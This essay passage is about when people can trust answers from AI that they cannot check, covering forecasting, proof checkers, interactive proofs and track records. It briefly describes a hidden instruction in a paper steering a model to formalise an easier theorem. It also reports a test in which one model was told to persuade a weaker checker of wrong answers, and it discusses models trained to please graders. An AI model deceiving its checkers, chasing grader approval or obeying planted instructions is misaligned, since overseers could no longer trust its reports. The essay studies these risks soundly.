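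One solution is in dispute. Sir Thomas Urquhart's *Logopandecteision* (1653) reportedly ends with two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that the model connected these numbers with the 32 sections of text printed just before them and solved them in 44 minutes. The security expert Bruce Schneier cited this as an example of AI doing well at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. But in the comments on Schneier (2026), *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, one reader linked to a claimed refutation, and another quoted an unsourced claim that the numbers are missing from the original edition.

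Shannon's reasoning suggests a way to test whether the solution works. If each number stands for one letter, the 64 letters have about 205 bits of redundancy, which is plenty to confirm a rule that takes a sentence or two to state. But every choice the solver makes, such as where to start counting or when to allow an exception, in effect lengthens the key, and with enough such choices a solver can get almost any couplet from 64 numbers.

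The contents of the Marmont letter were lost but never unknowable. Eugène's staff and Marmont presumably knew what it said in 1809. AFP's report in The Straits Times suggests that deciphering it without digital tools might have taken weeks, and Church says in the report that historians usually have more important problems to solve. Anyone who had spent those weeks on it after 1969 could probably have read it. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant material.

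New instruments can also make a lost fact recoverable. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised hundreds of scrolls at Herculaneum, and unrolling them risks destroying them. Researchers now X-ray the scrolls and use AI to find the writing inside. In June 2026 they announced the first complete virtual unrolling of one, a treatise on ethics.

### Chance and ignorance about the future

An event is chancy if everything that exists beforehand leaves more than one outcome open. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, the decay of a radioactive atom is chancy, because nothing about the atom determines when it will decay. Other events are just hard to predict. A solar eclipse surprises people who don't know astronomy, but its date follows from the motions of the Earth and Moon. Once a coin has landed under a cup, the outcome is no longer chancy, though anyone who hasn't looked should still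 give heads a probability of 50%.

If every event is completely determined by its causes, nothing is random in this sense, and a lottery draw is only extremely hard to predict. This makes little practical difference to a forecaster, because when the outcome depends on details nobody can measure, the best available forecast is still a probability.

The Brier score, a common penalty for bad forecasts, shows how ignorance and chance both contribute to errors. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of rain is *q*, given everything that anyone could measure, and a forecaster says *p*. The average penalty is

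*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

A forecaster who knows *q* can reduce the term (*p* − *q*)² to zero, because it comes from ignorance, but nobody can reduce *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from chance. If *q* is 0.7, even a perfectly informed forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21. The average is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, and someone who is always certain of rain has a penalty of 0.30, despite being right 70% of the time.

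### One forecast and a scored series

In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift gave Mars two moons, and in 1877 the astronomer Asaph Hall discovered that it has two. Swift had no evidence for them, since no telescope of the time could have shown them. Johannes Kepler had earlier suggested two, partly because the Earth had one known moon and Jupiter had four. Swift got the orbital periods wrong. He wrote that the inner moon goes round Mars in 10 hours and the outer one in 21½, but they take under 8 hours and about 30. Writers have invented many facts about other worlds, and people remember this one because it turned out to be true.

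A single true forecast from a model shows little unless we know how many false ones went with it. A series of forecasts is better evidence if the forecaster makes them all in advance and somebody scores every one. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets at least six out of ten right 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 right only about 3% of the time. These percentages hold only if the questions are unrelated. If ten questions are about the same election, one surprise may decide them all, and they are then little better as evidence than a single question.

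By this standard, AI systems had become skilled forecasters by the end of 2026. In September they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

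These results are strong evidence that the bots were not just lucky, but weak evidence that they foresaw anything people could not have, because the professionals did as well on the same questions. A large and lasting lead over the professionals would mean that the available evidence supported better forecasts than the best human forecasters were making. Even then, a 70% forecast leaves open whether the event will happen, and if the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, no forecaster could reliably predict the outcome.

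### Training a model only on the past

Researchers can train a model only on text from before a certain date and then ask it about later discoveries. This comes closest to testing whether a model can know something in advance. They don't have to wait for events to happen, as they would in a forecasting contest, so they can mark the answers at once, even when the discoveries took decades. Nobody can run the same test on living people. An astronomer today knows there is an eighth planet, and that would influence any estimate of whether the evidence of 1845 pointed to one.

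Neptune's position would make a good question for a model trained on text up to 1845. By then, astronomers had published observations showing that Uranus was straying from its expected path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would come that close about once in 180 tries. If the model gave the right position and a sound calculation, it would be hard to attribute its answer to luck.

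A good question needs an answer that the old text doesn't contain but does offer evidence for. The number of moons Mars has would be a bad question for a model trained on text up to 1876, because the model could get "two" from *Gulliver's Travels*. The ratios in which plants inherit traits would be a bad question for a model trained on text up to 1890, because Gregor Mendel had published them in 1866, although few biologists took notice until 1900.

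Text from after the date can also leak into the training data. A library may list a book under 1840 although the scanned copy has a preface from 1950. If one page in 100,000 has the wrong date, a collection of 10 million pages contains 100 pages of later text, and a single sentence about Neptune could be enough to reveal the planet to the model. Developers may also introduce modern knowledge if they use recent examples to train the model to answer questions. The question can reveal information too, since "Where is the eighth planet?" implies that there is one.

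Researchers could detect some leaks by asking the model about events decided by chance. For example, they could ask for the birthdays of 1,000 people born after the training cutoff. Guessing should get about three right, so a model that got 30 right would almost certainly have seen later text. But a score near three would not rule out a leak about another subject, such as planets.

The refutation of the Jacobian conjecture was an unplanned test of this kind, because the model came out before the counterexample did. It was less strict than a test with a model trained only on old text, since people who knew current mathematics wrote the prompts.

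Reliable success on such a test would suggest that the old text contained enough information to reach the answers, but not that people at the time had a fast enough method to do so. Failure would show less, because old text is scarce and a model trained on so little may simply be weak.

### Whether a model can separate ignorance from chance

A model that could tell which of its uncertain answers were due to ignorance could warn people about them, but token probabilities aren't enough to tell. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is some of the early work on this problem in ordinary text. Suppose a model gives a probability of 5% to "Finland" in "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland". The low probability is a warning, because there is one right answer, Sweden, and the model doesn't know it. The model might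 also give 5% to "lakes" in "Sweden has beautiful lakes", but only because "cities", "landscapes" and many other words would fit as well.

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Ahdritz and colleagues compared small models with larger ones from the same family. Where the small model was uncertain about the next token and the large one was nearly certain, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict these cases from the small model's internal activity alone. They used Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, so that the large model could not have memorised them.

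The best probes for a 7-billion-parameter model were given two tokens, one where the large model was nearly certain and one where it was about as uncertain as the small model, and identified which was which 94% of the time. Using only the small model's overall uncertainty gave 54%, barely better than chance. A probe trained on Wikipedia was still right 82% of the time on computer code, which suggests that it relied on something more general than patterns in encyclopaedia writing. But the researchers had left out the intermediate cases, which made the task easier.

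A second method makes its predictions without a larger model. Ahdritz and colleagues put a candidate answer in front of the question, for example "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", then had the model complete the same sentence again. If the model treats the question as having one right answer, it should tend to copy the candidate. If the sentence could end in many ways, as with "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", it should still give some probability to other words. In tests on LLaMA models, this method ranked pairs correctly about 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for simpler measures of uncertainty. It failed on another family of models, Pythia, which tended to copy whatever came before.

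The researchers concluded that neither method was ready for practical use, because the classifiers still missed too many cases of ignorance on realistic text. They also acknowledged that the large model is an imperfect stand-in for the truth, because its uncertainty looks like chance when it lacks the knowledge too. They suggested using a still larger model, which would help with lakes but not with Caesar's hairs. A model of any size would be uncertain whether the number of hairs was odd or even, so the method would treat the question like a coin toss.

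## When to believe an answer one cannot check

Most people who hear that VP and VNP differ could not follow the 70-page proof, let alone find it, yet they may have good reason to believe the result. With a model and a proof checker, people can know a theorem that nobody could have proved unaided. When there is no proof to check, someone might question the model, look at how often it has been right before, or take its word.

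### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians met a version of this problem in 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the proof to 1,834 cases and had a computer go through them, which took more than a month. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the result therefore rested on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. On this view, people know the theorem, but partly by experiment, much as they know the boiling point of water.

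Tyler Burge disagreed. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof often relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. She does not test her memory first, and "my memory is usually reliable" is not a premise of her proof. She is entitled to rely on it unless she has a reason for doubt. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it sped up reasoning that they understood and would have done themselves. They would lose that entitlement if they learned that the computer was faulty.

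Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept Burge's argument and ask whether it extends to language models. Taken alone, a model fails the test, because nobody can say step by step how it reasons. They compare it to Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, people have good evidence for the genius's next claim, but Duede and Davey do not count this as mathematical knowledge.

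Suppose a model writes a formal proof that is far too long for anyone to read, and a proof checker accepts it. People understand what the checker does, and could say at any moment, for example, that it is testing whether inference 15,435 obeys a particular rule. The checker can therefore serve the same purpose as Appel and Haken's program. People can learn from it that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, even if nobody ever understands how the model found the proof. If the model reports a proof but cannot produce it, people can rely only on the model's record.

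Duede and Davey want to show that such knowledge is a priori, meaning that it rests on reasoning, not observation. Someone deciding only whether to believe the theorem can leave that question open, since even Tymoczko thought people knew the Four Colour Theorem.

### Plus, quus and the tired reader

Tanswell and Berg take a more sceptical view in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. They start from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same results as "plus" until the total passes some number larger than anyone has reached, and then gives different ones. No finite list of correct sums can show whether somebody has learned plus or quus. A model also learns from finitely many examples, so however good its results have been, it may have learned a concept that differs from ours in the next case. For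 instance, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5.

One could raise the same doubt about people, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that such divergences are rare and easy to correct. Models already go wrong in odd and unpredictable ways. This seems a fair reason not to accept a proof merely because a model wrote it. But a proof checker does not use the model's concepts, and it would reject line 1,389.

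Without a checker, a person has to find that line, and Tanswell and Berg think people are badly suited to doing so. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur". A centaur's human head directs a strong animal body, whereas in the reverse arrangement the machine produces the reasoning and the human checks it for mistakes. Mathematicians who review a colleague's proof often concentrate on the main idea and trust the author with routine passages. But a model can make mistakes anywhere, including in places where no competent mathematician would, and its fluent style makes them hard to see. Staying alert for errors also becomes harder as they become rarer.

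Tanswell and Berg doubt that proof checkers remove the problem, because an ordinary proof first has to be translated into a formal language, probably by a model. The checker may reject the translation of a sound proof, or accept a translation in which the model has added an assumption or made the theorem trivial. A dishonest author could even hide an instruction in a paper to make the model translate an easier result.

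Most of these doubts are about whether the original proof was right. Someone who wants to know whether the *theorem* is true only needs a formal statement that matches what they mean and a proof of it that the checker accepts. The theorem is then true even if the original proof was wrong or was translated unfaithfully.

Hardware can fail too. Early Pentium processors, for example, divided certain numbers incorrectly. Anyone worried about that can run the checker on a different machine.

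### Reading the statement

According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the part of Lean that checks proofs is kept small so that people can audit it, and it can list every axiom on which a proof depends. But Lean cannot detect when a formal statement differs from what its author meant.

Suppose somebody wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes the claim this way: for every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, if *p* and *q* are both prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*. The mistake is easy to miss, but it makes the claim trivially true. If *p* = *q* = 4, neither is prime, so the "if" clause is false and the whole conditional is true for every *n*. A checker would accept a proof of a few lines, which would seem to solve a famous problem. The correct version says that *p* and *q* are both prime *and* *p* + *q* = *n*.

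A reader can find this mistake without knowing the proof, by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter. The reader does have to know the subject, so a layperson still has to rely on someone who does.

People may also want more from a checked proof than its conclusion. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) considers the view that being correct is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of insight. If that view is right, many correct proofs that no one can understand would do less for mathematics than people might expect from their number, though people could still learn from them which theorems to believe.

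### Asking questions of a stronger prover

For some computations, nobody expects there to be a written proof much shorter than the computation itself. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff found a way around this, called an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a powerful prover and chooses some of the questions at random. The exchange must be designed so that a prover who follows the rules convinces the checker of any true claim, while no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

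The sum-check protocol is the standard example, and MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) explains it step by step. The protocol applies to totals, including counts of solutions, for which nobody knows a short certificate. For example, the claim that "*x* or *y*" has 3 satisfying assignments means that three of the four ways to make *x* and *y* true or false make the phrase true.

The first step is to turn logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* gives the rules: "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes

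*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The polynomial *g* is 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 in the other three cases, so the claim is that the four values add up to 3. The prover and the checker work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The polynomial also accepts values other than 0 and 1, which have no meaning in logic but which the checker uses to catch false claims.

1. The prover adds up *g* over both values of *y* and leaves *x* open. Since *g*(*X*, 0) = *X* and *g*(*X*, 1) = 1, the result is *X* + 1, and the prover sends it.
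2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for *X* and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. The prover's formula gives 6 there, so the prover is now committed to the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 6.
4. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*), which is 5 − 4*Y*.
5. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for *Y* and gets 5 + 1 = 6, as required.
6. The checker picks another random number, say 2. The formula gives 5 − 8 = −3, which is 98 modulo 101.
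7. The checker works out *g*(5, 2) directly. It is 5 + 2 − 10 = −3, or 98, so the checker accepts.

The checker evaluated *g* only once, at a single random point, and never added up the four values.

### How the checker catches a false count

Suppose the prover claims that there are 4 satisfying assignments. The correct formula, *X* + 1, would fail at once, because 1 + 2 is not 4. The prover must send a different formula, perhaps 2*X* + 1, which passes because 1 + 3 = 4. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at *X* = 0. When the checker picks 5, the false formula gives 11 instead of the true value, 6.

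The prover now has to defend 11. The honest formula, 5 − 4*Y*, adds up to 6, so the prover sends, say, *Y* + 5, which gives 5 + 6 = 11 and passes again. When the checker picks 2, this formula gives 7. The checker finds that *g*(5, 2) is 98, not 7, and rejects the claim.

The prover escapes only if one of the checker's random numbers happens to be where a false formula and the true one agree. There is at most one such number out of 101 in each round, so the chance of accepting a false count is at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, with *m* variables, no power higher than *d* in any one variable, and a prime *p* in place of 101, the chance is at most

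*m* × *d*/*p*.

The prover must not be able to predict the checker's random numbers. If a cheating prover knew that the checker would pick 5, it could send 57*X* + 24. The values of this polynomial at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to the false count, 4, modulo 101. At *X* = 5 it equals 6, the true value, so the prover could be honest from then on and never be caught.

With two variables, the protocol takes more work than counting directly. For a formula with 50 variables, however, the prover has to deal with about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, while the checker needs only 50 rounds. If no variable occurs more than 20 times and *p* is about 10¹⁸, the chance that the checker accepts a false count is at most about one in a quadrillion.

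Is a sum-check exchange enough for knowledge? Tanswell and Berg would probably compare it to the Miller–Rabin test, which shows that a number is prime with as high a probability as one likes but which mathematicians do not accept as a proof. A proof should convince an expert by its steps alone. A record of a sum-check exchange convinces a later reader only if they also believe that the prover could not foresee the numbers the checker chose. This difference gives the checker no reason to doubt the count. The chance of a slip in an ordinary long proof is far greater than one in a quadrillion. The checker also does not have to take the argument for the protocol on trust, since *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

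### What an interactive proof can establish

Adi Shamir used sum-check to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a checker that runs in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such a checker can therefore use interactive proofs to verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, and to no others.

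Interactive proofs can establish more than NP certificates can. A list of 300 names can show that a group of 300 mutual friends exists. Nobody knows a short certificate showing that no such group exists, but an interactive proof can establish it. Interactive proofs cannot establish busy beaver numbers, because no program can compute them, or how many hairs Caesar had, because no computation determines it.

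The theorem also assumes a prover with enough computing power, and in Shamir's protocol the prover may need exponentially more time than it takes to solve the problem. Later protocols are more practical. MIT describes one by Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum in which the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation, provided that the computation does not have too many steps that must run in sequence. Checking then takes much less work than the computation itself. A language model with access to ordinary software could act as such a prover.

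### Models trained to prove their answers

Suppose Bob asks a model an algebra question and it answers 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that average doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to give an answer and then justify it to a checking program in an interactive proof. People write the checking program and prove that it rarely accepts a wrong answer, no matter how a model justifies it. Bob then needs to trust only that program.

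They tried this on greatest common divisors, which have a short certificate. For example, 6 divides both 48 and 18, and 6 = 3 × 18 − 48. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must therefore also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

A small model with ordinary training got 99.8% of the answers right but proved none of them. A version trained on records of successful exchanges with the checker got 98.8% right, and the checker accepted its proofs 60.3% of the time. With intermediate steps added to those records, the model got 98.6% right and the checker accepted its proofs 96.7% of the time.

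If the checker accepted no wrong answers, about 97% of the unproved answers from the 60.3% version were right, so a failed proof gave little reason to doubt an answer. Only about 58% of the better version's unproved answers were right, so its failed proofs gave more reason for doubt. The experiment shows that the training works, but not that it gives people answers they could not otherwise have, because anyone can work out a greatest common divisor by a quick and ancient method.

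### When a person does the checking

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human checker who misreads tables and gets tired, whereas classical theory treats the checker as a program that makes no mistakes. In the paper's main example, an organizer checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer draws one requirement at random, such as that a speaker, Lee, can attend both of her sessions, and asks the model for the relevant entries. If Lee's panel starts at 10:15 but her keynote lasts until 10:30, the claim fails, however persuasive the model's arguments are.

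If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, each random check exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a bound like this and a bound on the organizer's own mistakes, the chance of ever accepting a false claim can be kept below any chosen level, however the model adapts its answers to the questions.

More checks are not always better, because each one is another chance to reject a true claim. With 100 requirements and an organizer who does 90% of checks correctly, a schedule must pass more than 300 checks to reduce the risk of false acceptance to 5%. If every mistake led to a rejection, a perfect schedule would almost never pass.

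The method works much better when a single check can expose an error anywhere. To test a claimed product of two tables of numbers, a reviewer can add up the same randomly chosen columns in the second table and in the product, then check that multiplying the first table by the second table's sum gives the product's sum. A wrong product fails each check at least half the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five such checks keep the risk of false acceptance to 3.3%, while one attempt at the whole multiplication leaves it at 6.2%, because a long calculation gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. They chose the reviewer's error rates for illustration rather than measuring them in people.

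The researchers tested models in both roles, but without the prescribed random checks. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Questioning evidently helped, but error rates of 6% and 9% against two simple strategies don't set an upper limit on how often a cleverer deception could succeed.

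### Trusting a good record

People trust many sources only because those sources have been right before. If a model has answered 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time.

The inference depends on the new question being of the same kind as the 300 that were checked. Questions that people cannot check were not among those 300, and they tend to be harder. Models that add short numbers almost perfectly can fail on long ones, which is a practical example of quus.

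The tests by Zhang and colleagues show how a sign of accuracy can fail in the same way. On the GPQA questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. On much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, which is no better than chance. Anyone who had judged Haiku's approval by the easier questions would have been wrong to rely on it for the harder ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, still accepted right answers twice as often as wrong ones on the harder set.

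A model's track record can also mislead because of how developers trained it. Suppose one model selects the answers most likely to be true and another selects whatever its graders would accept. Both give the same answers where the graders can tell right from wrong, and they differ only where nobody can check. A perfect score on 10,000 checked questions is therefore equally likely from either model and cannot show which one produced it. Zhang and colleagues cite a real example of the danger, a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people who checked facts with a model's explanations worked faster but also accepted convincing wrong answers.

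The best guide to whether to believe such an answer is the model's record on questions where nobody could check its answer at the time but somebody checked it later. Examples include forecasts and open mathematical problems that people or other systems settled afterwards. Graders could not have rewarded the model for pleasing them on those particular questions.

Mathematicians may soon have to decide how far to rely on an AI's track record. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) observes that AI is increasingly able to guess the answers to very complex mathematical questions without anything like a formal proof, and it calls for standard procedures for citing such guesses. It would be sensible for a citation to include the AI's published success rate on similar questions.

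### Pictures of Neptune's moons

A good record needs to be accompanied by other ways of checking, as an online exchange about knowledge and AI shows. One participant asked for an example of useful knowledge that is not far easier to verify than to acquire. Another suggested the pictures of Neptune's moons, since verifying them would mean sending another space probe. The first replied that there are much cheaper ways to confirm a probe's findings, such as pointing a telescope at the moons or predicting their positions from physical laws.

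The second participant argued that people can trust a probe's pictures of Neptune's largest moon, which show black geysers and terrain like the skin of a cantaloupe, because a probe cannot deceive them. If an AI system with its own goals had supplied the same pictures, people would have to ask whether it was mistaken or had a motive to deceive them.

A telescope on Earth can confirm where one of Neptune's moons is but not what its surface looks like close up, so such checks cover only part of what a spacecraft's pictures show. People believe the rest because they know how the camera works. Engineers tested it on objects they could see for themselves, and nothing in its design would make it behave differently at Neptune. A language model may have as good a record as the camera, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why it should get the next question right. Research on the inner workings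 of models might eventually provide one, at least for some kinds of answer.

'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system, passed the Sun and disappeared into interstellar space. The longer people wait, the harder it becomes to send a probe after it. If a model described 'Oumuamua's surface today, people could in principle still check the description, but in time it would be as hard to check as a claim about Caesar.

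### Taking a model's word

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. If the woman in Leeds counts the coins in her jar and tells a neighbour there are 212, the neighbour knows it too, without counting. A model's answer may not give its reader knowledge in the same way.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT, argues against this. When people assert something, others trust them more or less afterwards depending on whether it was true. Listeners can ask what they meant, how they know and what they are still unsure about. They can also trace a claim to its origin. If Carol says that Alice lies and Bob says that Alice cheats, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. According to the essay, a model's text has no such speaker behind it, and its sentences are "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

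Several readers objected that this underrates models, which can look things up, correct themselves and answer further questions. The company that sells a model also has a reputation to lose. But a model's answers to follow-up questions may not reveal how it reached its first answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method of addition taught in school, which it had not used. So cross-examining a model is less informative than cross-examining an honest witness, unless the questions lead to something the listener can check.

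Another reader pointed out that whether this matters depends on the text. A post giving a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture that anyone could easily verify would be just as valuable if a model wrote it. But a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses would lose all its value, because readers need the accounts to come from people who were there.

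The jar in Leeds is closer to the case of the veterans. If the woman has told nobody how many coins it holds, a model that prints "212" cannot be passing on her count. If she posted the number online and the model repeats it, her neighbour can learn it from the model but is relying on her testimony. When no person has ever had the answer, the model cannot be repeating anyone's testimony, so listeners need a proof, a series of checks or a relevant record, as they would with a thermometer.

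Human testimony still matters when a model supplies a proof. Nearly everyone who believes that VP and VNP differ is trusting other people who ran Lean on the proof and read the formal statement, and that trust is reasonable.

### A source that never makes a false claim

Perhaps the ideal system would answer only when it is right and otherwise say "don't know". *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The paper calls a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. The system is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving each case that a human can provably solve.

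The proof adapts Gödel's and Turing's. Let *A* be a system that reads a program and outputs either whether it always halts or "don't know". The program *G* takes as input a program *P* and a record *T*. *G* first tests whether *T* is a genuine record of *A* concluding that *P* always halts. If not, *G* stops. If so, *G* runs *P* on the input (*P*, *T*) and then outputs something different from *P*'s output.

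If *A* is accurate, *G* always halts, because it runs *P* only when *A* has concluded that *P* always halts. Anyone who trusts *A* can therefore conclude that *G* always halts, but *A* can never reach the same conclusion. If it did, there would be a genuine record of its doing so, and *G*, given itself and that record as input, would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. *A* must therefore answer "don't know" or give no verdict. It cannot settle the case by assuming its own accuracy, much as ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

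Adding the answer about *G* to the system does not help, because the expanded system has its own *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks. They also consider a weaker accuracy requirement, under which the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, if the system always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99% and on which the system always abstains.

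The cases in the proof are unusual because each refers to the system that has to judge it, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem does not cast doubt on the answers that an accurate system gives. It also does not help anyone find out whether a system is accurate, because it takes trust as an assumption. If *A* has ever wrongly declared that a program always halts, the argument about *G* has a false premise, and *G* may run forever.
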